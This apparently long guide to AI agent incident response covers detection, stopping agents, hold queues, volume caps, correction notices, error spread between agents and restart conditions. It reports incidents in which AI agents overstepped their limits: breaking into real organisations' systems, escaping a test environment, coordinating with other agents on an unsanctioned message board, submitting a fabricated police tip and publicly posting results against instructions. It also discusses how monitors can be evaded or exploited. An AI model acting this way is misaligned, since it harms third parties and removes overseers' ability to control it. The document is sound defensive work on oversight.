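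False alarms interrupt work only if the detector can stop sessions. Snowflake reviewed 610 sessions that its detector had flagged before deciding whether to let it stop any. Snowflake's *Beyond the Prompt* reports that 21 were confirmed detections, 561 were authorised engineering or security work, and the rest were uncertain. Automatic stops would have interrupted about 27 legitimate sessions for every confirmed detection. Snowflake designed this detector mainly to find people misusing agents, so the ratio may differ for agents that exceed their limits.

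The shop can reduce the interruption by holding an email rather than rejecting it. Its monitor would hold about 109 emails a day, and the second check could release about 90 of them within seconds. The other 19 would wait for the engineer.

Later review is still necessary because a blocking check can use only information from before the action. It can't compare an email with the replies the agent will send that afternoon, or use the customer's answer as evidence. Blocking checks make most sense for sending, paying and deleting, and a later review of the complete trajectory can find problems that the individual checks missed.

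### Anthropic's July 2026 incidents

Anthropic learned in July 2026 how much a review can miss when it reads only a sample. Three of the four break-ins it assessed in September began in a test environment run by an outside company, Irregular. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environment connected to the internet without either knowing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that the models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, they took credentials and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of live data.

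The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, but Anthropic began looking only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It reviewed 141,006 test runs. On the first day it found signs that models might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations before it knew which runs had done harm. It identified the incidents the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it had reached by the time of its announcement had not noticed the intrusions.

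Only six runs were involved, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but says it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It doesn't give the size of the sample. A 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six runs, and a 10% sample would have had a less than even chance.

In August Anthropic concluded that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It wanted explicit limits in the prompt, a process for verifying that an environment is sealed, and monitoring that can intervene in real time. Extra layers help only if they don't fail for the same reason. Anthropic's prompt told the models they had no internet access, so the prompt and the configuration relied on the same mistaken assumption. A test connection to an outside website before each run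 would have exposed the error. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

In response, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access as well as attempts to escape. When it detects either, it blocks the action and ends the task, then alerts a person. Checking for internet access matters because the models in the July incidents had no need to escape.

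Ending the task on the first detection makes a weak classifier much more useful. A different Anthropic monitor, in its coding product, would have blocked only 7% of the model's actions in one of the incidents. If misses were independent, a monitor that caught 7% of actions and ended the run at the first detection would have a 90% chance of ending it within 32 actions. The misses are probably not independent, since a monitor that misclassifies an attack as a normal exercise may keep doing so. False alarms also accumulate over a run. If they were independent, a monitor that wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand would end 18% of harmless 200-action runs.

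Anthropic has since added a similar classifier to its training environments. It had to modify this version because, if the model simply lost its reward when detected, training could teach it to avoid detection rather than to stay within its limits.

### The order of work

Stopping an agent can destroy evidence needed to explain the stop, such as temporary files and working memory. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* therefore recommends capturing the agent's state before isolating it. It also recommends automatic revocation of credentials within minutes and a manual override. But an agent that keeps working while somebody copies files can do more harm. If copying took two minutes, for example, the shop's agent would send about 14 emails in that time.

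Pausing the agent before ending its run prevents most loss of evidence, because the agent's state stays intact while the engineer saves it. She can then revoke the agent's credentials and end the run. If the agent is doing something irreversible and doesn't respond to a pause, she should cut its access at once, even though she may lose some evidence.

The agencies' list of evidence includes model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), intermediate versions of the model, the environment, network logs, and actions the controls rejected. The shop rents its model and doesn't hold the weights, but it can record the exact model version and save the trajectories, instructions, refund policy and order records as they stood at the time. Refused tool calls deserve particular attention because they may show what the agent was trying to do before it found an action that worked. The agencies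 want logs to be tamper-resistant and time-stamped, so the harness should write them as the agent works, somewhere the agent can't change them.

Next, the engineer has to confirm that none of the agent's activity continues under another identity. The agent may have started a scheduled job or a second agent, or found a key that belongs to somebody else. She should revoke every credential it accessed, including any belonging to staff, and check the email provider's log for messages sent after the stop. The agencies also tell operators to rebuild compromised environments and remove hidden communication channels and other routes an agent could use to regain access. Single-use machines, which the operator discards after each run, leave fewer places to search.

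A short silence is good evidence that a fast agent has stopped. The support agent sends an average of 417 emails an hour, so while it is running, fewer than one minute in a thousand should pass without an email. But a minute of silence can't show whether a nightly job has been stopped, so the engineer has to check the scheduler for those.

Stopping the agent will leave some tasks half-finished. If a conversation takes the agent two minutes, about 14 are open at any moment. The agent may have recorded a refund without telling the customer, or promised one without recording it. Staff need a list of these conversations and the last completed action in each, so that they can finish the work or undo it. They also need to separately cancel any emails that have already left the harness for a queue.

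Alpesh Nakrani, a software practitioner, recommends a graceful stop in most incidents, letting each run reach a safe point before it ends. He would reserve a hard stop, which halts everything immediately, for cases such as runaway spending or an agent that is sending data out. The shop has less reason than most to wait, because sorting out 14 conversations takes perhaps an hour and a hard stop guarantees that no more wrong promises go out. An agent halfway through moving a database, however, may do more damage by stopping there than by finishing. Operators should not use a graceful stop on an agent that has interfered with its controls, because it gives the agent more time to act.

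### When a monitor or a control fails

The federal agencies want a shutdown policy for monitor outages. The shop's policy is to hold all email after the monitor has been silent for ten minutes. If the monitor becomes a blocking check and then fails, the harness must immediately either send emails without the check (failing open) or send nothing (failing closed).

The shop can decide separately for each kind of email whether the agent may keep sending it while monitoring is down. Replies about deliveries could continue (fail open), subject to the fixed rules that ordinary software still enforces, while emails that promise refunds would stop (fail closed). A one-hour limit on sending delivery replies this way would prevent a long outage from leading to a week of unmonitored email.

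A monitor outage and tampering can look identical at first. The monitor should run under an account that the agent can't use, and a separate system should record every change to the monitor. If the agent's identity appears in those records, or if nobody can explain a gap in them, the shop should treat the failure as tampering and stop the agent. The agencies also warn that the text a monitor reads may contain an exploit aimed at the monitor. Repeated crashes on one conversation are therefore suspicious, even if the monitor's account records look normal.

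The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies want shutdown policies for control failures too. If the harness doesn't carry out the pause command, the engineer should revoke the agent's credentials at the email provider, which doesn't depend on the harness. Each response needs a fallback that works through a different system.

### Who may stop it

The engineer on duty can halt outgoing email without asking anyone, but revoking credentials or pausing every similar agent may interrupt services she doesn't run. Saul says operators should decide beforehand how each containment option would affect the business and who may accept that impact, with approval limits based on the impact as well as technical severity. He warns that otherwise people improvise, and killing an agent or isolating a database can cause more damage than the attacker.

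The approval limit he recommends adds a delay when the harm may be greatest. The shop's managers could instead decide in advance that any engineer on the rota may use all seven responses in a critical event, and that only restarting the agent requires someone more senior. A needless stop would then interrupt service for a few hours, while the decision to resume would receive more thought.

Authority to stop an agent is harder to assign when the agent belongs to a vendor. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's technology chief should stop AI that is embedded in business software. The vendor can stop the model, possibly for all its customers, while the shop can withdraw the agent's access to the shop's email and orders. The shop should keep that power whatever the vendor promises, and should have a contact at the vendor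 who can act at night.

There must also be a technical way to stop the agent quickly. Nakrani describes a logistics team that had to install a new version of the software to turn off an agent, which kept running while they scrambled. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers of advanced AI to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut down" their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to SC Media's *AI kill switch legislation proposed amid concerns over rogue agents*. The bill would not give a customer like the shop its own way to stop an agent.

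### Whether software should stop agents automatically

The argument for automatic stops is that agents can act faster than people can respond. The shop's engineer needed 45 minutes to acknowledge an alert and halt the email. An agent that acts once a second would take 2,700 actions in that time. SC Media reports that OpenAI has acknowledged a need for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures". Check Point also sees a need for automatic stops when an attacker has hijacked an agent, because people can't keep up with actions at machine speed.

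Check Point regards a kill switch as a last resort when an agent is pursuing its task too eagerly, which is the more common case. Stopping the agent also ends useful work, and if users lose work too often, they look for ways around the controls. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that operators who can't tell how far an incident extends may suspend much more of a system than they need to.

Automatic stops can hide causes too. A run that ends at the first suspicious step leaves little evidence of what the agent would have done next. If the service then restarts automatically, the team may see only a brief interruption and never look for the fault. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* describes a feature that disables an agent after it has been triggered too often on the same records. Stopping the agent prevents waste but doesn't show why it was triggered repeatedly, so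 somebody who simply switches it back on may see the same problem again.

MuleSoft, a software vendor, addresses the worry about outages by making the stop reversible. It says its product can restore an agent to the exact state it was in, so a false alarm interrupts its work for only seconds. But somebody first has to establish that the alarm was false, which could take half an hour at the shop.

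The stronger objection to automatic stops applies to broad ones. If each of the 109 daily alerts from the shop's first monitor halted all email, and an engineer needed 45 minutes to clear each halt, the agent would run for less than a quarter of the day. If each alert held only the email that triggered it, about 100 customers would wait unnecessarily, most of them for seconds once the second check was in place. Software can safely hold a single email on its own, but it should impose a broad stop on its own only in cases such as a triggered tripwire or interference with the monitor.

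In between, the engineer should decide whether to widen a narrow stop. To preserve evidence of the cause, the harness can save the trajectory before every automatic stop and keep a broad stop in place until somebody has recorded a reason.

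## Limiting the spread of wrong messages

Stopping an agent prevents new messages but doesn't retrieve the ones it has already sent. By the time the shop's engineer halts outgoing email, some customers have read the false refund promise, and a few may have forwarded it. Messages to other software can spread faster, because a program may act on them or pass them on within seconds. Operators therefore need controls on the messages as well as on the agent.

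### The Philadelphia police tip

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages, including one about a homicide, and carried them out.

Reuters' *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to police website* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model wrote that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page contained no description of a suspect. The tip asked the police to get in touch if it was relevant, but the model had left the optional name and contact fields blank, so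 a detective who took it seriously would have had nobody to call.

The model's instructions had not ruled out submitting forms. The website's spam filter kept the tip from the police unit that vets such reports, though officials did not explain why the filter caught it. They told The Pulse of NH that a person reviews every tip before investigators follow it up, so the tip would have faced a second check if it had passed the filter. Both checks were run by the recipient and were outside Anthropic's control.

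Anthropic discovered the fake murder tip on 28 September, 72 days after its model sent it to Philadelphia police. Anthropic was rechecking its test results at the time, according to izvestia.kiev.ua's *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок*, which cites Bloomberg. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the company shut down the testing process and added a validation step for future tests. Anthropic told the police on 7 October and met with them the next day.

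*Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic called, and only then found it in the website's records. They published their own account on 9 October, before Anthropic's report, citing "full government transparency and accountability" in a statement to CBS News (*Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*). In the same statement, they called a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. The full delay was 81 days, including nine after Anthropic knew about the tip.

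Anthropic concluded from the transcript that the model was producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone, though it said further analysis might change that view. The distinction matters for retraining the model, but a detective would have seen a witness statement either way. Reuters notes that knowingly giving the police a false report is a misdemeanour in Pennsylvania, but that the law refers to "a person".

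Claude models have submitted other forms by mistake besides the tip. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four categories of unintended action. In one evaluation, Anthropic had told Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission, but the model submitted a form several times because it expected another confirmation page. In another, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

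izvestia.kiev.ua adds that Haiku 4.5 submitted 20 applications for US visas through the State Department's website. It presents them as part of the test that produced the police tip. They may instead belong to the evaluation in which the model expected a confirmation page, since Anderson describes the forms on a government website as a separate incident.

Both form-filling evaluations relied on the model to detect when a practice run had reached a live website. The harness could instead have blocked all form submissions to such sites, however the model classified the page.

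Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour. Search Engine Journal reports that the new measures blocked every one of the disclosed cases when Anthropic tested them. The test was necessary but easy, because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like. The cutoff has also forced Anthropic to drop some public evaluations and move others offline, and the web search benchmarks that developers use to compare models normally run on the live internet.

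### Hold queues and volume caps

A hold queue delays a message after the agent sends it, so that somebody can still cancel it before it is delivered. Many email programs have a version that lasts a few seconds, usually offered as an "undo" button. A volume cap limits how many messages an agent can send in a given time.

A worse fault than the one on that Tuesday can illustrate both controls. Suppose a change to the support agent's instructions makes it promise a $60 refund in every reply, even to customers who only asked about a delivery. The agent sends about 7 emails a minute. The alert goes out after five minutes, the engineer acknowledges it 30 minutes later, and she needs another 15 to halt outgoing email. Unless software intervenes sooner, about 350 wrong emails reach customers in those 50 minutes.

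With a 20-minute hold, the emails from the last 20 minutes are still in the queue when she acts, and she can cancel them. Only the first 30 minutes' worth, about 210, have gone out. In general, for a hold shorter than the time to the stop,

wrong emails delivered ≈ rate of wrong emails × (time from fault to stop − length of hold)

The cap limits the sending rate instead. Suppose the shop allows each new type of message to go out at most once every 36 seconds, or 100 times an hour, and counts replies written under changed instructions as a new type. The agent then sends about 83 wrong emails in 50 minutes, or about 50 if the shop also uses the hold.

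| Control | Wrong emails delivered | Effect on normal work |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 350 | None |
| 20-minute hold | About 210 | Every customer waits 20 minutes longer, and about 140 emails are always in the queue |
| Cap of 100 an hour on the new type | About 83 | About 317 of each hour's 417 customers get a reply under the old instructions, or wait |
| Both | About 50 | Both effects |

In this case, the cap limits wrong messages more than the hold does, but the shop has to keep the old instructions running alongside the new ones. Otherwise the backlog grows by 317 emails an hour, and about 2,500 customers are waiting after one working day.

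It is essential to spread the emails across the hour, because a cap that allowed 100 an hour in any pattern would let the agent use the whole allowance in the first 14 minutes. A 20-minute hold would then stop none of them, because all 100 would have left the queue by the 35th minute. If a new hour began during the fault, the allowance would reset and the total could reach 200.

A hold helps only if the warning comes from a monitor that reads the emails before delivery. If the first sign of trouble is a customer's complaint, the hold delays the complaint by as long as it delays the email, and just as many wrong emails get out. The monitor should therefore read emails as they enter the queue. It can also compare waiting emails with each other. One refund promise in a reply about a late parcel might be a special case, but 140 in a row are obviously a fault.

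Neither a hold nor a cap would have helped much on the original Tuesday. Holds are useful when detection is already fast, but the wrong promises went out for 6.75 hours, so a 20-minute hold would have stopped about three of the 56. Caps are useful against floods of messages, but the fault raised the agent's refund promises only from the normal 33 or so an hour to about 42, which is within the range of a busy day. Only a very tight cap would have stopped any of them. The scope statement's limit of 12,000 emails a day would not have stopped either fault, because the wrong emails replaced correct ones rather than adding to them.

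The cost of a hold depends on how much customers mind the wait. Suppose the shop suffers the all-refund fault once a year. The hold stops 140 wrong emails that would have cost $60 each, saving $8,400, but it delays 3.65 million emails. It is worthwhile only if a 20-minute wait costs the shop less than about a quarter of a cent per email, which is hard to be sure of. If the shop held only the emails that promise refunds, about 8% of the total, it would catch the same 140 wrong emails, and the hold would be worthwhile even if each delay cost nearly 3 cents. A shop like this one should therefore hold emails that commit it to pay money and send delivery updates immediately. Some risky messages, such as password resets, can't be held because the customer will give up long before 20 minutes have passed.

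The stop switch has to freeze the queue as well as the sending tool. Otherwise, emails already in the queue will keep going out for another 20 minutes despite the hold.

### Trial batches and approval of new messages

A trial batch sends a new type of message to a few recipients and waits for somebody to check the results before sending the rest. It works well for faults that are common. If a fault affects a share *q* of messages, the chance that a random batch of *n* contains at least one wrong message is

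1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If a fault affects 2% of emails, a batch of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one faulty email, and a batch of 150 has a 95% chance. A member of staff who spends a minute on each email could read 150 in two and a half hours. If the fault affects one email in a thousand, the batch would need about 3,000 emails to have the same chance, which is more than anyone is likely to read.

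The shop should first run new instructions on old conversations without sending anything. But only real recipients can reveal that a link doesn't work or that most of them misread a sentence. The shop has to give customers in the batch time to reply, so everyone else gets the new wording a day or so later. That delay is harmless for a change of tone, but if the new message warns customers about a dangerous kettle, a smaller batch and an hour's wait would be more sensible.

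The shop should choose the batch at random. Customers who write in the morning may ask different questions from those who write in the evening, so the first 150 emails of the day could miss a fault that affects replies to evening emails. The shop also has to watch for updates by the model's provider, which could alter the agent's replies even if nobody at the shop has changed the instructions. It should keep to one model version where the provider allows that, and run a trial batch whenever the version changes.

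Approval suits entirely new kinds of message, such as the agent's first email to a courier company about a lost parcel. The agent drafts the email and a person decides whether to send it. After staff have approved a few emails of this kind without changes, the shop can move the type to a trial batch, then to a capped rate, and eventually to ordinary sending. Staff review each type only while it is new, so the number of requests stays low enough for them to read. People who need the first few messages may have to wait, for example until morning if the agent drafts a parcel query at midnight.

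Of these controls, only approval would probably have stopped the Philadelphia tip. The model sent the police one message, so a volume cap would not have applied. A 20-minute hold would not have helped, because nobody looked until about 72 days after it would have expired. A trial batch might have exposed the problem if a reviewer had happened to read a run in which the model submitted a form. If a person had been required to approve every submission, that person would have seen the invented witness statement and could have recognised at once that it should not go to the police.

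Such a rule has to specify the kind of action rather than the recipient, because every recipient was new. The same applies to an allowlist for an agent that explores random pages. If submissions alone produced too many requests, Anthropic could have blocked all submissions and had the model fill in copies instead.

Public posts need the strictest controls because nobody knows who will read them. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, an unreleased OpenAI model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private and posted them publicly on GitHub. An operator can delete such a post but can't find out who copied it. The support agent has no reason to post publicly, so the shop should block such posts rather than hold them for approval.

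### Correction notices

Some wrong messages will get through. The shop then has to correct them quickly to limit the damage, even if the law doesn't require it to tell the recipients.

The shop should send corrections only to people who received a wrong email. If 350 of the day's 10,000 emails were wrong, writing to everyone would avoid an investigation but make 9,650 customers doubt a correct answer, and many of them would write in to ask. The shop can use the email provider's log to find who received an email during the fault, and the stored trajectories to check what each email promised. If it can't tell the two groups apart within a few hours, it can write first to the customers whose emails contain a refund promise and check the unclear cases afterwards.

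A person should write the correction. The agent that made the mistake may repeat it, and even a healthy agent would phrase 350 corrections in 350 ways, some of them wrong. Ordinary software can insert each customer's name and order number into a fixed text:

*Our email of 3 November said that you could return your opened kettle for a refund. This was a mistake, and our policy does not cover opened goods. Please do not send it back. If you have already posted it, reply to this message and a member of staff will help you.*

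The correction notice tells the customer which statement was wrong, what is true and what to do. It should arrive in the same email thread as the original message. An unexpected email about money looks like fraud, and cautious customers will ignore it, so the shop should also show the notice on the customer's account page.

A correction is a new type of message and can also go wrong. A mistake in matching names to orders would send 350 people somebody else's details. The shop should send 20 first and check them. After that, it should lift the cap of 100 an hour, because the remaining 330 would otherwise take more than three hours.

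Not everyone will read the correction in time. If 30% of the 350 customers haven't opened it after a day, about 105 people still believe the promise, and the shop may need to phone those with the most expensive orders. It can't reach anyone who was forwarded the original message. Paying the refund to some customers who missed the correction may be cheaper than arguing about it.

In Philadelphia, Anthropic corrected the tip by calling the police. The call could be short because no investigator had acted on the tip. Otherwise, the police would have had to trace, 81 days after the event, who had read it and what they had done as a result.

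### How errors multiply between systems

People naturally slow the spread of wrong messages. Most customers who receive a false refund promise don't pass it on, and the rest take time to do so. Software may forward every message within a second of accepting it.

A simple calculation shows when this becomes dangerous. Let *R* be the average number of further wrong messages that each wrong message causes. Epidemiologists use the same quantity to describe how an infection spreads. One wrong message causes *R* more, which cause *R*² more, and so on, so the average total is

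1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *R*)  when *R* is below 1

If *R* is 0.5, one error produces two wrong messages, counting the first. If *R* is 0.9, it produces ten. If *R* is 1 or more, the total number has no limit.

Suppose the support agent tells four other agents that the shop now refunds opened goods. Each one accepts the error half the time and, if it does, tells four more, so *R* is 4 × 0.5 = 2. The number of wrong messages doubles each round and totals about 2,000 after ten rounds. If a round takes a minute, the total reaches 2,000 well before the engineer acknowledges an alert.

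Now suppose that a check examines each message before the recipient uses it, for instance by comparing the claim with the refund policy, and catches 80% of errors. Only a fifth get through, so *R* falls to 0.4 and the average total to about 1.7. The check doesn't need to be perfect. With *R* at 2, anything that catches more than half of the errors brings it below 1, although a check that only just manages this leaves little margin:

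| Share of errors the check catches | *R* | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | No limit |
| 45% | 1.1 | No limit |
| 60% | 0.8 | 5 |
| 80% | 0.4 | 1.7 |

An error can spread with "no limit" only if the supply of recipients is endless. A company with 50 agents will run out of new recipients after a few rounds, though the same agents can go on sending each other the error. An error with an *R* of 2 can also die out by luck, so an operator that sees this happen once should not conclude that its system is safe. In the example, the error dies out about 9% of the time if each recipient decides independently, mostly because all four of the first recipients reject it.

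The assumption most likely to make this calculation misleading is that the check misses errors at random, so an error that gets through once will probably be caught the next time. But the check may miss a fifth of errors because it can't recognise them. If it relies on an out-of-date policy document, for example, it will approve the false refund rule at every step. For that error, *R* is still 2, and it spreads as if there were no check. Agents that run on the same model can also all miss the same errors.

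Operators therefore also need limits that don't depend on recognising the error. They can cap how many times a message passes from agent to agent. With *R* at 2 and a cap of three passes, one error produces 15 wrong messages on average before it stops spreading. The cap also stops correct messages that need more than three passes, so a person has to forward those. Operators can also send each message to fewer recipients. If only two of the four agents need to know about refunds, *R* falls from 2 to 1 when refund messages go only to those two, and a modest check is then enough to bring it below 1.

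Shared notes are harder to control than messages. If the support agent writes the false rule into a file that every agent consults, the rule reaches each new reader without anyone sending a message, and it stays in the file until somebody deletes it. Each entry should therefore record its author and the evidence for it, and expire unless somebody renews it. The agents should take the refund policy only from the policy document, which only staff can change.

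### Auto-reply loops

Email systems had this problem long before AI agents. Suppose two colleagues switch on automatic replies before going on holiday, and one has left a message for the other. The second mailbox replies that its owner is away, the first replies to that reply, and the exchange continues until a mailbox fills up or an administrator intervenes. Each message causes exactly one more, so *R* is 1 and the total grows steadily. Mailing lists can be much worse. If an automatic reply goes to a list on which three other members have automatic replies switched on, it causes three more, so *R* is 3.

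The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued a standard against such loops in 2004. Keith Moore's *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, known as RFC 3834, asks automatic responders to follow a few rules:

- Label each automatic message in a header field named "Auto-Submitted", which software reads but people normally don't see.
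- Don't reply automatically to a message that carries this label.
- Don't send the same "away" notice to the same person again for several days, with seven as the recommended default.
- Send automatic replies in a form that doesn't invite an automatic error report if delivery fails.

Software can follow these rules without understanding the message. The label reduces *R* to zero if both sides act on it. If the other side doesn't, the seven-day rule still ends the loop after one reply. That rule does little harm in normal work, since a colleague who writes twice in a week is still told once that the recipient is away.

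The rules need some changes before they will work for agents. An agent often has good reason to answer an automatic message, such as a courier's notice that a parcel is lost, so the shop can't ban all such replies. The seven-day rule applies to repeats of the same response, but an agent words each reply differently. A program that compares texts would treat every reply as new, so it is safer to count replies. The scope statement limits the support agent to one email per conversation, but that doesn't help if a customer's own AI assistant answers each email and the shop's system treats every answer as a new conversation. At one exchange a minute, each could send 1,440 emails in a day. A limit of three automatic replies per order per day would pass the matter to a person after three minutes, though it would also inconvenience the occasional customer who writes four times.

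Labels help people as well as software. The Philadelphia tip appeared to come from a human witness, and nothing on the form identified it as AI-written. A label would have let the police discard the tip or ask Anthropic about it in July. But labels are voluntary, and an agent that invents a witness may also omit the label, so the harness should add it.

### Experiments on errors passing between agents

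The acceptance rate of one half in the example is invented, and real rates depend on the agents and how the operator connects them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared several ways of organising agents. When agents worked separately and nothing checked their answers before the system combined them, the team amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 under a central coordinator. The separate agents didn't exchange messages, so the larger figure reflects the lack of a check rather than errors spreading between agents. The comparison still supports having one component check results before others rely on them.

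*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang et al., 2025) tested teams in which some agents had deliberately been made faulty. Performance fell least in teams with a hierarchy, in which one agent directed others that could also talk to each other. It also fell less when agents could challenge the messages they received or when an additional agent inspected and corrected messages. That inspector corresponds to the 80% check in the calculation. The tasks included writing code and solving mathematical problems, where an error is often easy to demonstrate. An inspector may do worse with a claim about company policy that it cannot look up.

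*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in conditions closer to those of an office. Twenty researchers spent two weeks with agents that had email accounts, a chat service and lasting memory, and some of the researchers tried to mislead them. They recorded unsafe practices that spread from one agent to another and agents that consumed resources without limit, among other problems. The paper presents selected cases, so it shows that these problems happen but not how often.

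Developers have begun to test how often agents accept one kind of wrong message. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists "unauthorized coordination", defined as carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents, among the failures that its recent evaluations cover. An operator could measure its own agents' acceptance rate by sending them a false but harmless claim and counting how many repeat it.

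The result might not match the rate in real use, because models sometimes recognise a test. OpenAI found that models which often reason about what an evaluation is looking for respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, not less often as one might expect. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in production. Such a test is therefore more reliable for comparing two set-ups than for deciding whether *R* is 0.9 or 1.1.

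### The Hugging Face incident

In all these examples, the operator had deliberately connected the agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents communicated through a channel that OpenAI had not provided.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, using agents that ran on versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without their usual safeguards. According to Transformer, the agents escaped from the test environment and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, including the answers to the test. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI agents, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August, that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that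 about 700 of them had joined the attack.

Early accounts described the break-in as cheating to get the answers. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring software worked. Either way, the messages were wrong in that they drew agents into work nobody had assigned to them, though what they said may have been true.

The totals come to about 58 messages and files per agent, and 58% of the agents took part in the attack. We can't calculate *R* from these totals without knowing which messages led to which others. But each post on a message board can reach every agent that reads the board. With 1,199 potential readers, *R* is above 1 even if only one reader in a thousand acts on a post and writes another. Removing the board is much easier than checking messages well enough to bring that share below one in 1,199.

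The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it to its own test. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and it moved to contain them (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). The extent of the agents' communication became public only with the August reports.

A monitor that reads one trajectory at a time could easily miss such coordination. Reading one file and writing another looks like ordinary work, and only comparing several trajectories shows that one agent's output has become another's input. The number of messages, more than 70,000 in this system, should have been a much simpler signal. It is hard to set a baseline for agents that normally talk to each other, but isolated agents should send no messages at all, so the first one justifies an alarm.

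To use that signal, an operator has to know where messages could pass between agents. Any place that one agent can write to and another can read is a possible channel, even if nobody designed it as one. At the shop, this includes the notes on customer orders, which both the support agent and the chat agent can edit. The shop can look for other channels by placing a harmless, unusual phrase in one agent's working files and searching the other agents' trajectories for it. If the phrase turns up somewhere unexpected, the shop has found a channel to close or monitor.

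Closing a channel that agents share may interrupt useful work. If the chat agent can no longer read order notes, a customer who has already explained a problem by email will have to explain it again. The shop could instead let both agents read the notes but allow only the order system and staff to write them.

Messages stay in a channel after the agents are paused. An agent that starts fresh the next morning can read the old posts on a message board and continue the others' work. The engineer should save a copy of the board as evidence and then empty it before any agent runs again.

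## Restarting the agent and telling those affected

Once the agent is stopped and its message channels are empty, the shop needs the same staff to get it running again and to tell everyone it misled, or whose systems it touched, what happened. Managers want the agent back because customers are waiting for answers. But the notices shouldn't wait for the restart, because a repair can take weeks and the people affected can't protect themselves until they know.

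### Conditions for restart

The federal agencies give recovery a practice of its own, which comes down to five conditions:

1. Rebuild the agent from a known good state.
2. Fix the cause.
3. Confirm that the monitors, logs and stop mechanisms work.
4. Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it.
5. Record who accepted the remaining risk.

The harness has to be repaired before the replay, because a replay with the fault still present provides little evidence about the repaired harness. The replay has to come before anyone accepts the risk, since they need some idea of its size to decide sensibly.

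For the rebuild, National Law Review lists model weights, harness code, tool configurations and container images (packaged copies of the software an agent runs in). The shop's equivalents are the model version, the instructions, the refund policy and the agent's permissions. The latest backup may already contain the fault, so the team should find the first wrong email and restore a version from before it. The shop should keep the sending tool disabled while it rebuilds, because going back to an earlier version can also cause harm. Knight Capital increased its losses by removing new code from servers that were working properly.

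The cause may be a single sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "Make returns easy for the customer", which the shop can quickly rewrite. If the agent exploited a security weakness, the agencies want the operator to patch it or report it to whoever can. If a laboratory is still training the model, the repair can itself teach the model something. The agencies therefore ask for "training-safe recovery", procedures that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make later misconduct harder to detect.

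If nobody finds the cause, the shop could let the agent answer questions about deliveries and leave refunds to staff, which is inconvenient but safer than restarting everything.

Operators can check the controls in less than an hour with an invented conversation. A draft that promises a refund on an opened kettle should raise an alert, opening the planted order should stop the agent, and the pause command should freeze the queue. The logs should show all three. The Vanguard USA recommends that operators also validate egress allowlists, the lists of outside addresses an agent may contact, before a restart.

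### Replaying the incident

To check whether its new controls would have caught the fault, the shop feeds the stored trajectories to the new monitor in order, without running the agent, and notes when the first alert appears. On the Tuesday of the fault, the agent sent 56 wrong emails, about one every seven minutes. A monitor that reads every email and catches 90% of the wrong ones should have a 99% chance of flagging at least one of the first two, which would raise an alert within about a quarter of an hour. If the first alert comes only at the thirtieth wrong email, more than three and a half hours in, the new monitor is much weaker than the shop believed.

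A monitor that flagged every email would also pass this test, so the shop has to run harmless conversations through it and count the false alarms. It should also vary the wrong emails, because a monitor adjusted to catch "full refund on opened goods" may miss the same promise in other words. Eurasia Review suggests a stricter standard, in which the operator reproduces the original failure where that is safe and shows that the revised controls survive "a comparable challenge".

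The shop also wants to know whether the repaired agent would make the same promise again. For this it gives the agent the 56 customers' messages, with a dummy in place of the sending tool, and reads the new drafts. One correct draft per customer proves little, since the model's output varies. Ten drafts for each make 560. When a fault doesn't appear in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n* with 95% confidence:

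3 ÷ 560 ≈ 0.5%

The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because ten drafts for one customer tell the shop less than ten drafts for ten customers.

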